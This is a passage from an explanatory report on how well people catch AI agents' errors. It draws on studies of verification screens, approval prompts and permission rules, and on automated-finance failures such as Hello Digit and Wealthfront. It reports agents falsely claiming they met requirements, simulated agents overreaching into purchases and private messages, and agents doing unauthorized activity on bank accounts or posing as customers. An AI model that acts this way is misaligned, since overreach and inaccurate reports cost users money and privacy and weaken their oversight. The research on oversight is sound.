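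The final interface combined the specification with the full list of steps. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on one led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four tasks with this interface and four with the original display, and half of the agent's answers in each set were wrong.

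When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, down from 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The improvement came from rejecting fewer right answers.

When users missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 before. With the new interface, they were more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one, which averaged 4.2.

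The researchers suggest that the green check marks may be partly to blame. They filled in the marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met still got a green check mark. The mark looked like the result of an inspection but only repeated the agent's claim. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a company designing such a screen should worry about it.

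### Do these results apply to everyday errands?

Most people will never ask an agent to write Python or research a question with five conditions. They will ask it to order groceries or book a flight. They know what they wanted, and a shopping cart is easier to read than a page of code. The pizza task supports this objection, since it produced by far the fewest wrong results.

People can also miss errors in errands. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked online with a simulated assistant on six tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on the group, participants could edit the plan, correct each action, do both or only watch. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so its error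 rate is a poor guide to that of current agents, but how people responded to its errors is still useful.

The plans for the first three jobs were flawed, yet between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit them said they trusted each one. In the currency job, the user had asked for two exchanges. The plan combined both into one step, and the assistant carried out only one. Nobody who only watched got the right result, but about half of them trusted the result they got. They could have caught the error without knowing anything about finance, by noticing that one of the two exchanges was missing.

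Giving people more control had mixed effects. Letting them correct the assistant's actions on the Japan trip raised the share of correct results from about 6% to 23%, because some people noticed that the itinerary it had chosen didn't match the request. Letting them edit the alarm plan, which was already right, lowered the share from 95% to 75%. Users who check a correct plan without knowing what a good result looks like can introduce errors.

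In the same study, people with more experience of automatic assistants trusted this one more and saw less risk in using it. They were slightly worse at telling correct results from incorrect ones, and their tasks turned out no better. The relationship was weak, and it may run the other way, since people who trust assistants may use them more. But *Looks Fine to Me* also found no benefit from familiarity, so these results give no reason to think that people will learn to catch errors just by using agents for longer.

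A study of manipulative websites seems more encouraging. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 22 people who did eight online tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. The sites contained 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are designs that push users toward choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box that is already checked. People avoided ten of the 16 kinds more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. For harmful default settings, avoidance rose from 33% when working alone to 80% when supervising.

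Participants said they hadn't noticed a dark pattern in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone, but many had stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Such caution requires no expertise and can work well. It was also unusually easy here, because participants were watching a recording and could skip the rest of a task without losing anything, whereas someone who needs a train ticket tonight has more reason to let the agent continue.

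The supervisors also tended to look only where the agent looked. Knowing what they wanted was less useful because they could miss a product that fit better. One accepted a pack of trash bags that the agent had picked, then went back to the site and realized that the bags might be too small. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

Even people who design an agent's display can find it hard to follow. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) asked 14 people at a large technology company to design an agent for a real coffee chain's website. One participant set the agent to show only the names of its actions, then asked it to recommend something with oat milk. The agent opened the menu categories one after another, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was working properly.

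Errands often leave evidence that an ordinary person can read, and a programmer has no great advantage in counting the items in a cart. Many more people can therefore check the outcome, though they won't necessarily do so. Checking the outcome also helps much less when the error lies in an assumption or option the agent never showed.

### Which skill helps, and who has it

Subject knowledge remains the most plausible advantage, though only one small study supports it and a larger one found no benefit. It also helps only with tasks in that subject. Knowing Python helps a user check a billing program, and knowing that aquariums may charge local residents less helps with checking the family passes, but neither helps with the other task. The same user can therefore be an expert on one task and a beginner on the next.

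The effect of general computing skill is harder to assess because researchers have mostly studied people who have a lot of it. The Microsoft results show that this skill isn't enough, but they can't show how much it helps because nobody in those studies lacked it. Someone who can't find the order page, or doesn't know that a website can show different prices to different visitors, would presumably do worse.

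Those people are missing from most of this research. Besides the technology employees, the participants included programmers aged 19 to 35 in *Looks Fine to Me* and 22 people who supervised Operator, all but one of whom had a university degree. The 248 users of the simulated assistant were more varied, but were experienced online study participants aged 18 to 50.

The 2023 Survey of Adult Skills gives the best picture of the wider public's skills. It was run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. According to Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, the survey tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, representing 673 million people. It tested literacy, numeracy and what the OECD calls adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal when the situation may change.

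On average across OECD countries, 18% of adults lacked even the most basic proficiency in all three skills tested (literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving), according to the OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive*. These adults have trouble with simple texts and basic arithmetic. Their share was 7% in Japan and 44% in Chile, according to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024). In reading alone, 26% of adults scored at the lowest levels, Human Resources Online reports.

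The problem-solving results are the most relevant to agents. In an article on Israel's results, Madan explains that low scorers struggle with problems that have several steps or require keeping track of several things at once. Only 5% of adults across the OECD reached the level at which people can adapt to unexpected changes, even when that means rethinking the whole problem.

Checking the aquarium answer requires all three skills. The user has to read a price list, multiply tickets by visits, notice that one price is a guess, and then redo the calculation. Technology employees ended up with the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts.

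The survey didn't test anyone on checking an agent's work, so it doesn't show how often the public would catch an agent's mistakes. It also left out everyone over 65. People who find the survey's tasks difficult might give agents simpler jobs or ask a relative to look at the result. They might also rely on agents most for the forms and calculations they can't check. A provider that tests its confirmation screens only on its own staff will learn very little about how these people, or people over 65, would use them.

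## How much time does checking take, and when is it worth spending?

Someone who could check an agent's work may still be right not to bother. If an agent buys the wrong $3 bag of rice, ten minutes of checking costs more than the mistake. A simple rule compares the two. Checking pays when

**p × d × L > c**

Here p is the chance that the agent made an error, d is the chance that this user's check finds it, L is the loss the user avoids by finding it, and c is the cost of the user's time.

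### A $400 hotel booking

Suppose an agent books a $400 hotel stay that the user can cancel for free until midnight. If the booking is for the wrong month and the user doesn't notice by then, they lose the whole $400. Assume the agent gets 5% of such bookings wrong and a check takes ten minutes, which costs $3.33 if the user's time is worth $20 an hour. Ten minutes is a reasonable guess, since people in the second Microsoft study took about six to nine minutes to judge a finished task.

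The values of d come from the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which beginners fixed 16.7% of silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. These values only illustrate the arithmetic, because each comes from a handful of people fixing Python code, and the rates for hotel bookings could be very different.

| | Less skilled user (d = 0.167) | More skilled user (d = 0.571) |
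|---|---|---|
| Value of a check when p = 5% | $3.34 | $11.42 |
| Value of a check when p = 1% | $0.67 | $2.28 |
| Longest check worth making when p = 5% | 10 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Longest check worth making when p = 1% | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |

At an error rate of 5%, the less skilled user gains one cent from a ten-minute check and the more skilled user gains about $8. At 1%, checking isn't worthwhile for either, because a ten-minute check would be worthwhile only for someone who catches at least 83% of errors. Each user still has an expected loss of $4 per task (1% of $400). Over a hundred such bookings, the chance of at least one error is about 63%.

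The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a $4 bill, which is wrong for someone who would miss rent if they lost the $400. It ignores false alarms, such as when a user "corrects" something that was already right. It counts only time, but the oversight burden, meaning everything that checking demands of a user, also includes skill and worry. It also doesn't account for changes in L over time. L drops to zero once the user can no longer undo the error, and it grows every month if the error is a recurring charge that nobody notices.

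p is the hardest number for a user to find because providers don't show an error rate beside each booking, so people guess from experience and from how much is at stake. In the interviews that preceded the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that regular AI users already weighed their checking in roughly this way. One would not use AI output directly for high-value work but readily accepted it when little was at stake. Another knew they checked too little and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

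Programmers seem to accept some errors in order to work faster. In a survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25.0% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Another 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. Almost all respondents (99.1%) had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Careful readers reported this less often, but the survey can't show that reading was the reason.

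### Checking while the agent works

A user who waits until the end to check may find an error only after the agent has built twenty more steps on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for better moments to pause. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and filling a shopping cart. When something was wrong, people usually confirmed the problem, went back through the steps to diagnose it, corrected it, and had the agent redo the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking everything was no better, and one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" if every step needed a check.

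The researchers then built a model that places the pauses to minimize the expected total time. Each extra pause adds an interruption but leaves less work to redo after an error. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

That saving depends on how often the agent fails. The study cites success rates of roughly 30% to 60% on long tasks for models at the time, so pauses could prevent a lot of wasted work. With a more reliable agent, most pauses would interrupt a run that was going well, and fewer would be worth the time.

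*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, a Microsoft Excel add-in agent that involves its user much more closely. PISTA pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. A side panel explains the step, shows the formula and highlights the cells it uses. The user can ask about the step, correct it, or try a different approach without losing the first version.

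By April 2026, eight people had tried an early version of PISTA. They liked following the steps, but too many small ones disrupted their work, and they often didn't know what to question. Then 16 people, twelve of them graduate students, did two finance tasks of about 15 minutes. Each person did one task with PISTA and the other with a plain agent that changed the spreadsheet and summarized what it had done. One task was to price orders from a separate price sheet, and the other was to calculate expected revenue and remove duplicates.

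| | PISTA | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Average length of a prompt | 13 words | 28 words |

People understood the work better with PISTA, but their spreadsheets were hardly more correct. The count of detected problems includes some that the tool flagged. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement. It also doesn't report how long people took with each version, so it gives no value of c to weigh against the gain in understanding.

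Twelve of the 16 participants felt more ownership of the result with PISTA, which matters to a person who has to defend the spreadsheet to a manager. But PISTA could also make users less careful. One participant trusted it more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough."

### Setting rules in advance

A user could decide beforehand what the agent may do, instead of watching it work. This looks like an efficient use of time because one decision can cover hundreds of later actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the idea in August 2026 in a preregistered experiment, one whose main analyses were fixed before the data came in.

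The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. The overreach included attempts to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and post publicly that the user was traveling.

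One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions an AI model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model flags actions | User's own rules |
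|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who were asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than those who saw flagged actions. Only the 20-point gap remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time.

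The rules failed mostly because participants still had to decide case by case. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted about most actions, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, 133 were approved by a person and 15 were allowed by an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was understandable for spending, since the agent needed to buy some things and not others. But both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only ten of 35 people chose "never" for private information, perhaps because they couldn't know what the agent might need later. Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 then let the agent read their private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 people who approved every action.

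Yan's experiment can't show why the rule-writers approved more. They may have assumed that anything that reached them had already passed a filter. Selection may also have contributed, because people who set "never" for a category didn't see its prompts. But selection can't explain the overall result, which counts the automatic refusals as successes.

Checking took little time here but still worked poorly. At $20 an hour, the time spent approving all 18 actions cost about 79 cents, or four cents each, far less than the lounge pass. Even the people who saw every action let through 40% of the overreach. No real money or messages were at stake, so they may have taken less care than they would at home. Participants also felt about equally in control whichever method they used, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

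### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Reviewing plans is a better use of time, perhaps because a plan describes the overall direction of the work, while a single command may mean little by itself.

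Anthropic also measured attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a normal user. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most prompts. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had little at stake from the start. In the hotel example with a 5% error rate, a fall in d from 17% to 5% cuts the value of a check from $3.40 to $1.

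Many users have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands run on their computer. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the automated check to most of its Claude apps, so people who never write code will also see fewer prompts.

People let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

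Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and it could be a better use of time than clicking through prompts. But the numbers don't show that the interruptions catch errors. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who dislike an agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

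For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about why they stop watching agents. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar ones, and said there were too many to go through. Another said an agent isn't much faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

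Deadlines also led people to check less. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work expected to read nothing, test whether the result ran, and ship it. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

Three-quarters of people (76.6%) looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% looked harder at unexpected requests. This fits the rule, since such actions tend to have a higher L or a higher p. But people who check this way can miss harmful actions that look routine. For example, if an agent pays the usual supplier from the wrong account, its request looks much like last month's.

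### Why a better agent's errors are harder to catch

When an agent becomes more reliable, p falls, which makes checking less valuable. But d tends to fall too. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of practitioners said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. In the coding experiment, a visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly, and users of a reliable agent rarely see one.

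The kinds of errors probably change as well. Developers find crashes and absurd answers more easily than plausible mistakes, so the obvious failures are likely to disappear first, leaving mistakes such as a booking for the right hotel on the wrong weekend. People who rarely find errors also get little practice in recognizing them.

A better agent can therefore leave more undetected errors than a worse one. The figures below are for the more skilled user and 1,000 hotel bookings at $400 each, with each check costing $3.33.

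| Agent's error rate | What the user does | Errors made | Errors missed | Losses plus checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Checks every booking | 50 | About 21 | About $11,900 |
| 2.5% | Checks every booking | 25 | About 11 | About $7,600 |
| 2.5% | Stops checking | 25 | 25 | $10,000 |
| 1% | Stops checking | 10 | 10 | $4,000 |

If the error rate halves from 5% to 2.5% and the user stops checking, the number of missed errors rises from about 21 to 25. The user is still better off than before, because the time saved is worth more than the extra losses, but continuing to check would have saved them about $2,400. At a 1% error rate, stopping is the right choice.

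This assumes the stakes stay the same. Someone who trusts an agent with hotel bookings may next trust it with a rental deposit, and a 1% chance of losing $4,000 costs as much on average as a 10% chance of losing $400. A sensible user would start checking again when the possible loss rises, but someone who has formed the habit of not checking may not.

### Who has ten minutes?

The rule's advice is odd for people with very little time, because it values time by hourly pay. It values ten minutes of checking at $1.67 for someone who earns $10 an hour and at $10 for someone who earns $60, so low-paid people should check more often than well-paid people. That would be reasonable if both could trade ten minutes for money, or money for ten minutes, whenever they liked. But someone with two low-paid jobs may not have ten free minutes before the hotel's midnight deadline, and would also find a $400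 loss harder to absorb.

Carers can lack uninterrupted time. A man looking after a parent with dementia may be at home all day without getting ten minutes in a row. If he has to stop halfway through comparing a contract with his request, he may need to start again, so a ten-minute check takes longer or he finds less. Checking time also depends on how someone reads the evidence, since a screen reader presents one item at a time.

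People who handle many accounts have more to check. For example, a woman might use an agent for five tasks a week in her own household and ten more for her two parents. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take two and a half hours a week, compared with 50 minutes for her own tasks alone. If every task also brings several approval prompts, she may soon reach the stage at which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing.

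These experiments provide little evidence about such people because the researchers paid participants for their time. Yan paid $10 for about 11 minutes, and Sabouri and colleagues gave a $30 gift card for an hour. The results show what people catch when they have agreed to check as a job. A carer with the same skill who is checking a pharmacy order at eleven at night would probably catch less.

The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues give some support for that guess. One AI user described being "more mindless" when rushing, and another said that when really busy, they might not even notice. Being short of time can therefore reduce d as well as raise c, and the person may not realize it. The interviewees were students and professionals, though, so we can't tell from their accounts how large the effect would be for carers or people with several jobs.

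Someone who can't check everything can still use the rule to decide what to check first. If the woman with three households' tasks has half an hour on Sunday, she can do three of the fifteen ten-minute checks. She should choose the tasks where checking is likely to save the most money, and start with any whose deadline is near. She should probably spend more time on a $900 insurance renewal that she understands well than on a $60 grocery order, or on an investment form she couldn't judge even in an hour.

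To make that choice, she needs the amounts and deadlines in one place. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. A short list sorted by cost and deadline would make that record quicker to use, but if the agent writes the list, it can leave out a purchase. She would do better to start from her bank's list of payments, which will show that money has gone even if it doesn't show what the agent bought.

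## What does automated consumer finance show about who notices errors?

A bank's list of payments helps only someone who reads it. Long before AI agents arrived, savings apps, subscriptions and robo-advisers (services that invest clients' money automatically) were moving money for people who rarely looked. Some of these products went wrong for years, and regulators and economists later worked out much of what customers could have seen at the time.

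### Hello Digit's overdrafts

Hello Digit sold a $5-a-month app for people who had trouble saving. In August 2022 the CFPB (the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator) fined the company $2.7 million, partly because the app had overdrawn customers' bank accounts. The overdrafts happened in five steps:

1. The customer gave the app access to a checking account. Hello Digit promised that it "never transfers more than you can afford" and offered a "no overdraft guarantee".
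2. An algorithm read the account data and decided when to save and how much.
3. Hello Digit moved that amount into an account in its own name, which it held for the customer's benefit.
4. If the transfer took more than the account could spare, the customer's bank charged an overdraft fee.
5. The customer asked Hello Digit to refund the fee, and the company often refused.

The CFPB alleged that Hello Digit knew its algorithm sometimes relied on stale or inaccurate information, and knew that 1–2% of users were incurring overdrafts because of the service (Goodman and Tilley, 2022, *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company*). Hello Digit settled without admitting this.

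Customers could see the overdraft fee even though they could not see how old the data was. The fee came from a different company, had a name that most people understand, and cost them money. They complained about overdrafts every day and had sent nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017. Hello Digit had known about the problem from its inception, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022). The people affected noticed the fault years before the regulator's order, but it continued.

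Customers also couldn't easily tell how common the problem was. If 2% of users incurred overdrafts, the other 98% had good reason to think the app worked, and someone with a single overdraft could easily blame bad luck. Only Hello Digit could add up the complaints. Similarly, agent users see only their own few results, while the provider can see thousands.

The CFPB ordered at least $68,145 in refunds for claims that Hello Digit had denied. At $35 per overdraft fee, a common price at the time, that would cover about 1,950 fees, or less than 3% of the requests. Because the refund total is a minimum, it can't be used to calculate how many valid claims the company denied.

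Hello Digit also kept a significant amount of the interest on customers' savings after telling them it would not. This was much harder to notice because the money was in the company's accounts, and the missing interest caused no fee and didn't appear on customers' bank statements. A customer would have had to wonder what those accounts earned. The CFPB described daily complaints about overdrafts but none about interest.

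### Wealthfront's unwatched trades

Wealthfront, a robo-adviser, offered tax-loss harvesting. Its software sold investments that had lost value so that clients could deduct the losses from gains or other income and pay less tax that year. The US wash-sale rule limits this. If the software sells a fund at a $1,000 loss on March 1 and the client's account buys the same fund again on March 15, the client can't use the loss that year.

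The facts of what went wrong come from the order of the US securities regulator, the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018):

1. From October 2012, a paper on Wealthfront's website told clients that the company monitored all their accounts with it to avoid any trade that might trigger a wash sale.
2. Wealthfront had not programmed its software to do this. Wash sales could occur when the software rebalanced a portfolio or when a client directed a trade.
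3. At least 31% of the accounts in the program had some wash sales by mid-May 2016, when the false statement ended.
4. On December 21, 2018, the SEC fined Wealthfront $250,000, partly for unrelated advertising violations, and the company agreed to send every client a copy of the order within 30 days. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A client whose account had a wash sale in late 2012 might therefore have waited six years for an explanation.

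Clients could see their trades, and US brokers report many wash sales on the tax form they send out each year. But a client who saw a wash sale listed had to know what it meant, remember the promise on the website, and realize that the two conflicted. A client who checked only whether the service was saving them tax would have found that it was, because wash sales affected only about 2.3% of the harvested losses from 2014 to 2016.

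Checking for wash sales would not have been worth most clients' time. For a client with $10,000 of harvested losses and a 25% tax rate, wash sales would affect $230 of the losses, or $57.50 of tax. The wash-sale rule usually delays that tax benefit rather than eliminating it, so at a 5% annual return, a one-year delay costs about $2.88. If the client's time is worth $20 an hour, that amount covers less than nine minutes of checking, and comparing a year of purchases and sales would take much longer.

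The SEC didn't explain how it discovered the fault, and its order doesn't mention client complaints. IA Watch's *Enforcement Cases Against Robo-advisers Illustrate Continued Focus on Model* (2019) notes that SEC examiners had listed robo-advisers as a priority in 2017 and 2018 and expected to look at their disclosures and marketing. It is therefore plausible that an examination uncovered the fault, but this isn't confirmed.

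| | Overdrafts | Missing interest | Wash sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer could see | A fee from their bank | Probably nothing | Two trades close together, often with an entry on a tax form |
| When | Soon after the transfer | Never, unless they asked | At the time of the trades, then at tax time |
| What they had to know | That they hadn't overspent | That the savings were earning interest | The tax rule and the company's promise |
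| Who is known to have noticed | Customers and the company | The CFPB | The SEC |

This pattern fits the coding experiments, in which people did better when they knew what to look for. But the evidence comes from two companies, and regulators don't choose cases at random. Errors that neither customers nor regulators noticed can't appear in an enforcement record.

### Charges that appear on every statement

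Subscriptions give a much larger sample of people who have a record and don't act on it. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used data from a large US payment card network to study ten popular services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security. Subscriptions normally renew automatically, so researchers usually can't tell whether a customer thought about renewing. But when a card expires or goes missing, the customer usually has to enter new card details to keep the service. If many people cancel then, some of them had probably been paying for something they no longer wanted.

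Many subscribers cancelled around the time their card was replaced. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month around a card replacement. The study followed more than 600,000 subscriptions and found the drop at all ten services, whether the card changed six, twelve or eighteen months after sign-up.

To turn this into an estimate of attention, they modeled what a subscription is worth to a customer each month, minus its price. Call that v. It changes gradually:

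**v this month = ρ × (v last month) + a random change**

Here ρ measures how persistent the customer's interest in the service is. A customer who is paying attention cancels when v falls below zero, but an inattentive customer renews whatever v is. The chance of paying attention in a given month is λ, which the model sets to 1 when the card changes. The researchers then looked for the values that best reproduced the cancellations at each service.

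The average estimate of λ was 0.18, so a typical subscriber made an active decision in roughly one month out of six, though the estimates varied a lot between services. The table shows what three levels of attention would mean for someone paying $15 a month for a service they didn't want.

| | Chance of an active decision each month | Average time until one | Chance of none in a year | Average cost |
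|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest service | 4.5% | 22 months | 58% | $333 |
| Average of the ten | 18% | 5.6 months | 9% | $83 |
| Highest service | 50% | 2 months | Below 0.1% | $30 |

In the model, inattention raised the companies' revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to 230%. If customers had to renew actively every six months, the extra revenue would fall by 45%.

Besides inattention, another possible explanation is that some people know about a charge but put off cancelling because it is a nuisance. The researchers built a second model on that assumption, and it fit the data about as well as the inattention model for half the services. They think inattention is probably the stronger force but call their evidence circumstantial. They also checked whether people had moved their subscriptions to another card. Grocery spending recovered completely after cards were replaced, which suggests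 that most people kept using the same account.

Einav and colleagues found no meaningful differences between cardholders based on the demographics of the area where they did most of their shopping. But their model estimated that the 1.4% of customers who had used their card for a cash advance were less attentive, and the effect of inertia on revenue was 75% larger for them. Cash advances are an expensive way to borrow, and the researchers treat using one as a sign of low financial sophistication.

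A subscription that someone has stopped using isn't an error, and the customer once agreed to it. If an agent signed a user up for something they never wanted, they might notice sooner because the name on the statement would be unfamiliar. But they might also assume that a charge from an agent's purchase was legitimate. Either way, the study is a reason not to assume that people who receive a monthly statement check it every month.

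### When people get a free record

Banks send statements automatically, but Americans have to request their credit files, the records lenders use to judge borrowers. Each of the three national credit bureaus must provide a free copy every year, and they now offer one online every week. In 2012, before weekly access, the CFPB estimated that fewer than one in five people obtained a copy in a year.

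Those who look often find something. The best evidence is a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent to Congress in 2012. In it, 1,001 people reviewed nearly 3,000 of their own reports, usually one from each bureau. The results narrowed at each stage:

- 26% identified at least one potentially important error
- 21% got a bureau to change a report after they disputed it
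- 13% saw a change in a credit score
- 5% had an error serious enough that it could have made them pay more for a loan or insurance

A member of the research team went through the reports with these people and encouraged them to dispute mistakes, so the 26% is better evidence of what people can find with help than alone. It also omits some errors, because people can't always tell that a balance or date is wrong. In 2021, Consumer Reports asked nearly 6,000 volunteers to check their own files. About a third found an error, but only 11% found one in their account information. The two studies defined errors differently and the volunteers chose to take part, so we can't attribute the gap to the help alone.

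People who found an error could not always get it corrected. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded. Eighty-four still believed that something on their report was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. An agent's user could easily be sure of a mistake too, but unable to persuade the company that holds the record.

Disputes are also more common in groups that might be expected to be worse at checking. The CFPB's *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (2021) examined auto loans, student loans, credit cards and store cards. Younger people, people with low credit scores, and residents of mostly Black or Hispanic neighborhoods were much more likely to have disputed accounts on their files. For nearly every type of credit, people in mostly Black neighborhoods were more than twice as likely to have a disputed account as people in mostly white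 neighborhoods.

These groups don't necessarily check more carefully. They may face more errors, and they may also apply for credit and get turned down more often, which gives them a reason to look. Some pay credit-repair companies to file disputes for them. The number of disputes depends on how many errors exist, how many people notice them and how many think complaining is worthwhile, and the CFPB's data can't separate the three. A bank or agent provider that counted complaints to find out which customers its software fails would have the same problem. A group might never complain because its results are good or because nobody in it has time to read them.

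### Which agents can reach an account in 2026?

Agents with access to bank accounts are the latest development in this history. In October, Cohen (2026) named Meta's Muse, Instinct and OpenAI's Dots as agents moving into consumer finance, in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*. Financial companies have responded in very different ways.

JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab said within one week that outside agents can't move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). They let authorized connections read balances. But Robinhood, a trading app, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, are opening their services to customers' agents, Pizzolato's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* (2026) reported in June. Visa had also partnered with OpenAI on payments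 by agents.

| What the software can do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Read an account | Authorized connections to the four large firms |
| Move cash between a customer's accounts | JPMorgan's own Smart Cash service, in development |
| Pay for things | Agents that use Visa's payment system; an Amazon tool that buys when a price drops |
| Act in a trading account | Customers' agents at Robinhood and Coinbase |

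Banks are building their own assistants too. Schwab's assistant, Charley, will at first handle information and administrative tasks but won't trade, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of American coverage. Schwab also plans a controlled connection that would let outside AI models see balances and help with research but not transfer money. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, considers it too risky to let AI make financial decisions without a person's approval.

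For a user who wants to check an agent's work, it is sensible to let the agent read accounts but not make payments. A mistaken summary of an account does no harm until somebody acts on it, and the user can still compare it with the account itself. But many people will want the agent to make payments too. According to PYMNTS, 37% of the heaviest AI users already rely on AI more than on anything else to manage their money, though that group is far from typical. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, a local news investigation from Utah, cites a Visa survey in which only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments.

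Products differ in what they show the user before a payment. With the Amazon tool that KSL's reporters tested, a shopper sets a target price and the tool buys the item if the price falls far enough, which may be weeks after the shopper approved the purchase. Visa is building spending limits and approval controls for agents, which could add a confirmation closer to the payment. PYMNTS found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before completing a purchase, although the approval-prompt experiments suggest that many would grant it without much thought.

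There is still little public information about errors. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, reported that banks were already seeing agents carry out unauthorized activities and were rewriting their terms to ban them. Wurster said Schwab blocks dozens of attempted logins by agents each week, though not yet hundreds, and he took this as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their finances.

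That number is weak evidence about errors, because a blocked agent can't make any. It may be weak evidence about trust too, because Schwab can count only the agents it recognizes. An agent that passes for the customer would be missing from Wurster's weekly report.

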